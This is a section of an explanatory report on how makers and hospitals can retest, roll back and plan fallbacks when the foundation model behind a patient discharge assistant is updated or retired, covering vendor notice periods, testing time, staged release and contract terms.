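| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | Standard access ends, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
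| Microsoft | 60 days, with a retirement date normally set 18 months after launch | Standard services switch to a replacement, or stop if the customer has turned off automatic upgrades |

These notice periods are not always reliable. OpenAI and Microsoft both allow shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Shutdown dates can also change, as Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* show for three Gemini 2.5 models.

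Sixty days may be too short for a full retest. The discharge assistant's main test requires 160 hours of reading. Two physicians who can each spare one day a week would need ten weeks, or 70 days, not counting long conversations or repairs. If they score only version B's replies and the maker reuses version A's old scores, the reading takes five weeks. But the physicians then know which version they are scoring, and a failed test would require another round with new cases. Six months is enough time for two full rounds.

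Microsoft makes a replacement model available for testing about 90 days before it retires the old one on its global service, but only about 30 days before on some reserved services, which is less time than even the five-week test takes. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved customers of its regional standard service to GPT-5.1, which that service had not previously offered. A maker could test GPT-5.1 beforehand only on a different service from the one its patients were about to use.

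A maker can gain time by testing likely successors when they come out instead of waiting for a retirement notice. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and recommended it in November as the replacement for Opus 4.5, which was due to retire in January 2027. A maker that began testing in September would have had four months before the retirement date, rather than two.

The maker should also keep its own copies of its tests and results. OpenAI is due to close Evals, a service customers have used for such tests, on 30 November 2026. From 6 January 2027, it will also stop existing customers from starting new self-service training jobs, so a maker that planned to repair version B by training it further will need another method.

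### Who does the testing

The supplier knows most about what changed in the foundation model, but it doesn't test the discharge assistant's prompt, leaflets or filters. The assistant's maker can test the whole product and should test it against the full set of limits. Because the maker also has a commercial interest in releasing the update, the final comparison needs clinicians who had no part in choosing that update.

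The hospital can test what the maker can't easily see, such as its own leaflets, how its patients write and its connection to the record system. A local check of 100 or 200 cases is too small to confirm that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, but it could reveal that version B can't read the hospital's medication lists. Patil and colleagues recommend that procurement contracts require notice of updates, evidence of performance and a way to investigate incidents. They also warn that hospitals with the worst staff shortages are often the least able to pay for local testing. These hospitals could share one set of cases and results, but each would still need to check its own leaflets and connections.

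The contract should also give the hospital permission to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine suppliers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation.

### Rolling back

If version B fails after reaching patients, the maker needs to return to version A. It should restore the whole approved combination of model, prompt, library, filters and settings, because a prompt written for version B may not work with version A's model.

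After an alarm, the maker can act at once or run another test first. Waiting for a second alarm makes it very unlikely that the maker will act on a false one, but a real rise from 2% to 5% would set off both alarms only 45% of the time. For a serious failure, rolling back first and investigating afterwards is safer. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* recommends restricting the affected use after even one credible severe failure that nothing else would have caught, however good the average score.

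A gradual release limits the harm from a faulty update. If the company serving ten hospitals gives version B to 5% of patients, it collects about 200 replies in three days. If the update raises the rate of serious errors from 2% to 5%, about six of those patients would get seriously wrong replies because of it. Releasing version B to everyone would raise that number to about 120 over the same three days.

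Rolling back doesn't help patients who have already received bad advice. The maker needs to record which version wrote each reply so that the hospital can find, for example, everyone who mentioned a swollen leg while version B was in use. Version A should also restart these conversations from the medical facts so that it doesn't repeat version B's reassurance.

### When version A is gone and version B fails

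A maker may be able to keep version A a little longer by switching hosts. Microsoft, for example, planned to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI. Some makers could avoid forced retirement by running an open model on their own computers, but they would be responsible for its security and upkeep, and it might not meet the limits either. A maker could also keep a tested model from another supplier in reserve. That model needs the same tests as version B, repeated whenever the maker changes the prompt or library.

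If none of these is available, it matters why version B failed. Suppose it meets every absolute limit but is slightly worse than version A, enough to exceed the non-inferiority margin. Once version A is gone, the hospital has to choose between version B and whatever patients would use instead. If that is a telephone line that misses more emergencies, version B may be the safer choice. The maker should include this exception in its plan before testing.

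If version B misses too many emergencies, the case for using it is much weaker. The maker could restrict it to questions about diet and appointments, but patients may still describe an emergency while asking about food. The restricted version therefore also has to meet the limit on missed emergencies, perhaps with a fixed rule that sends any message mentioning symptoms to a nurse.

Otherwise, the hospital has to fall back on the ward's telephone number. A hospital that receives 50,000 messages a year would have to answer about 137 calls a day, so it needs to arrange staff before version A is retired.
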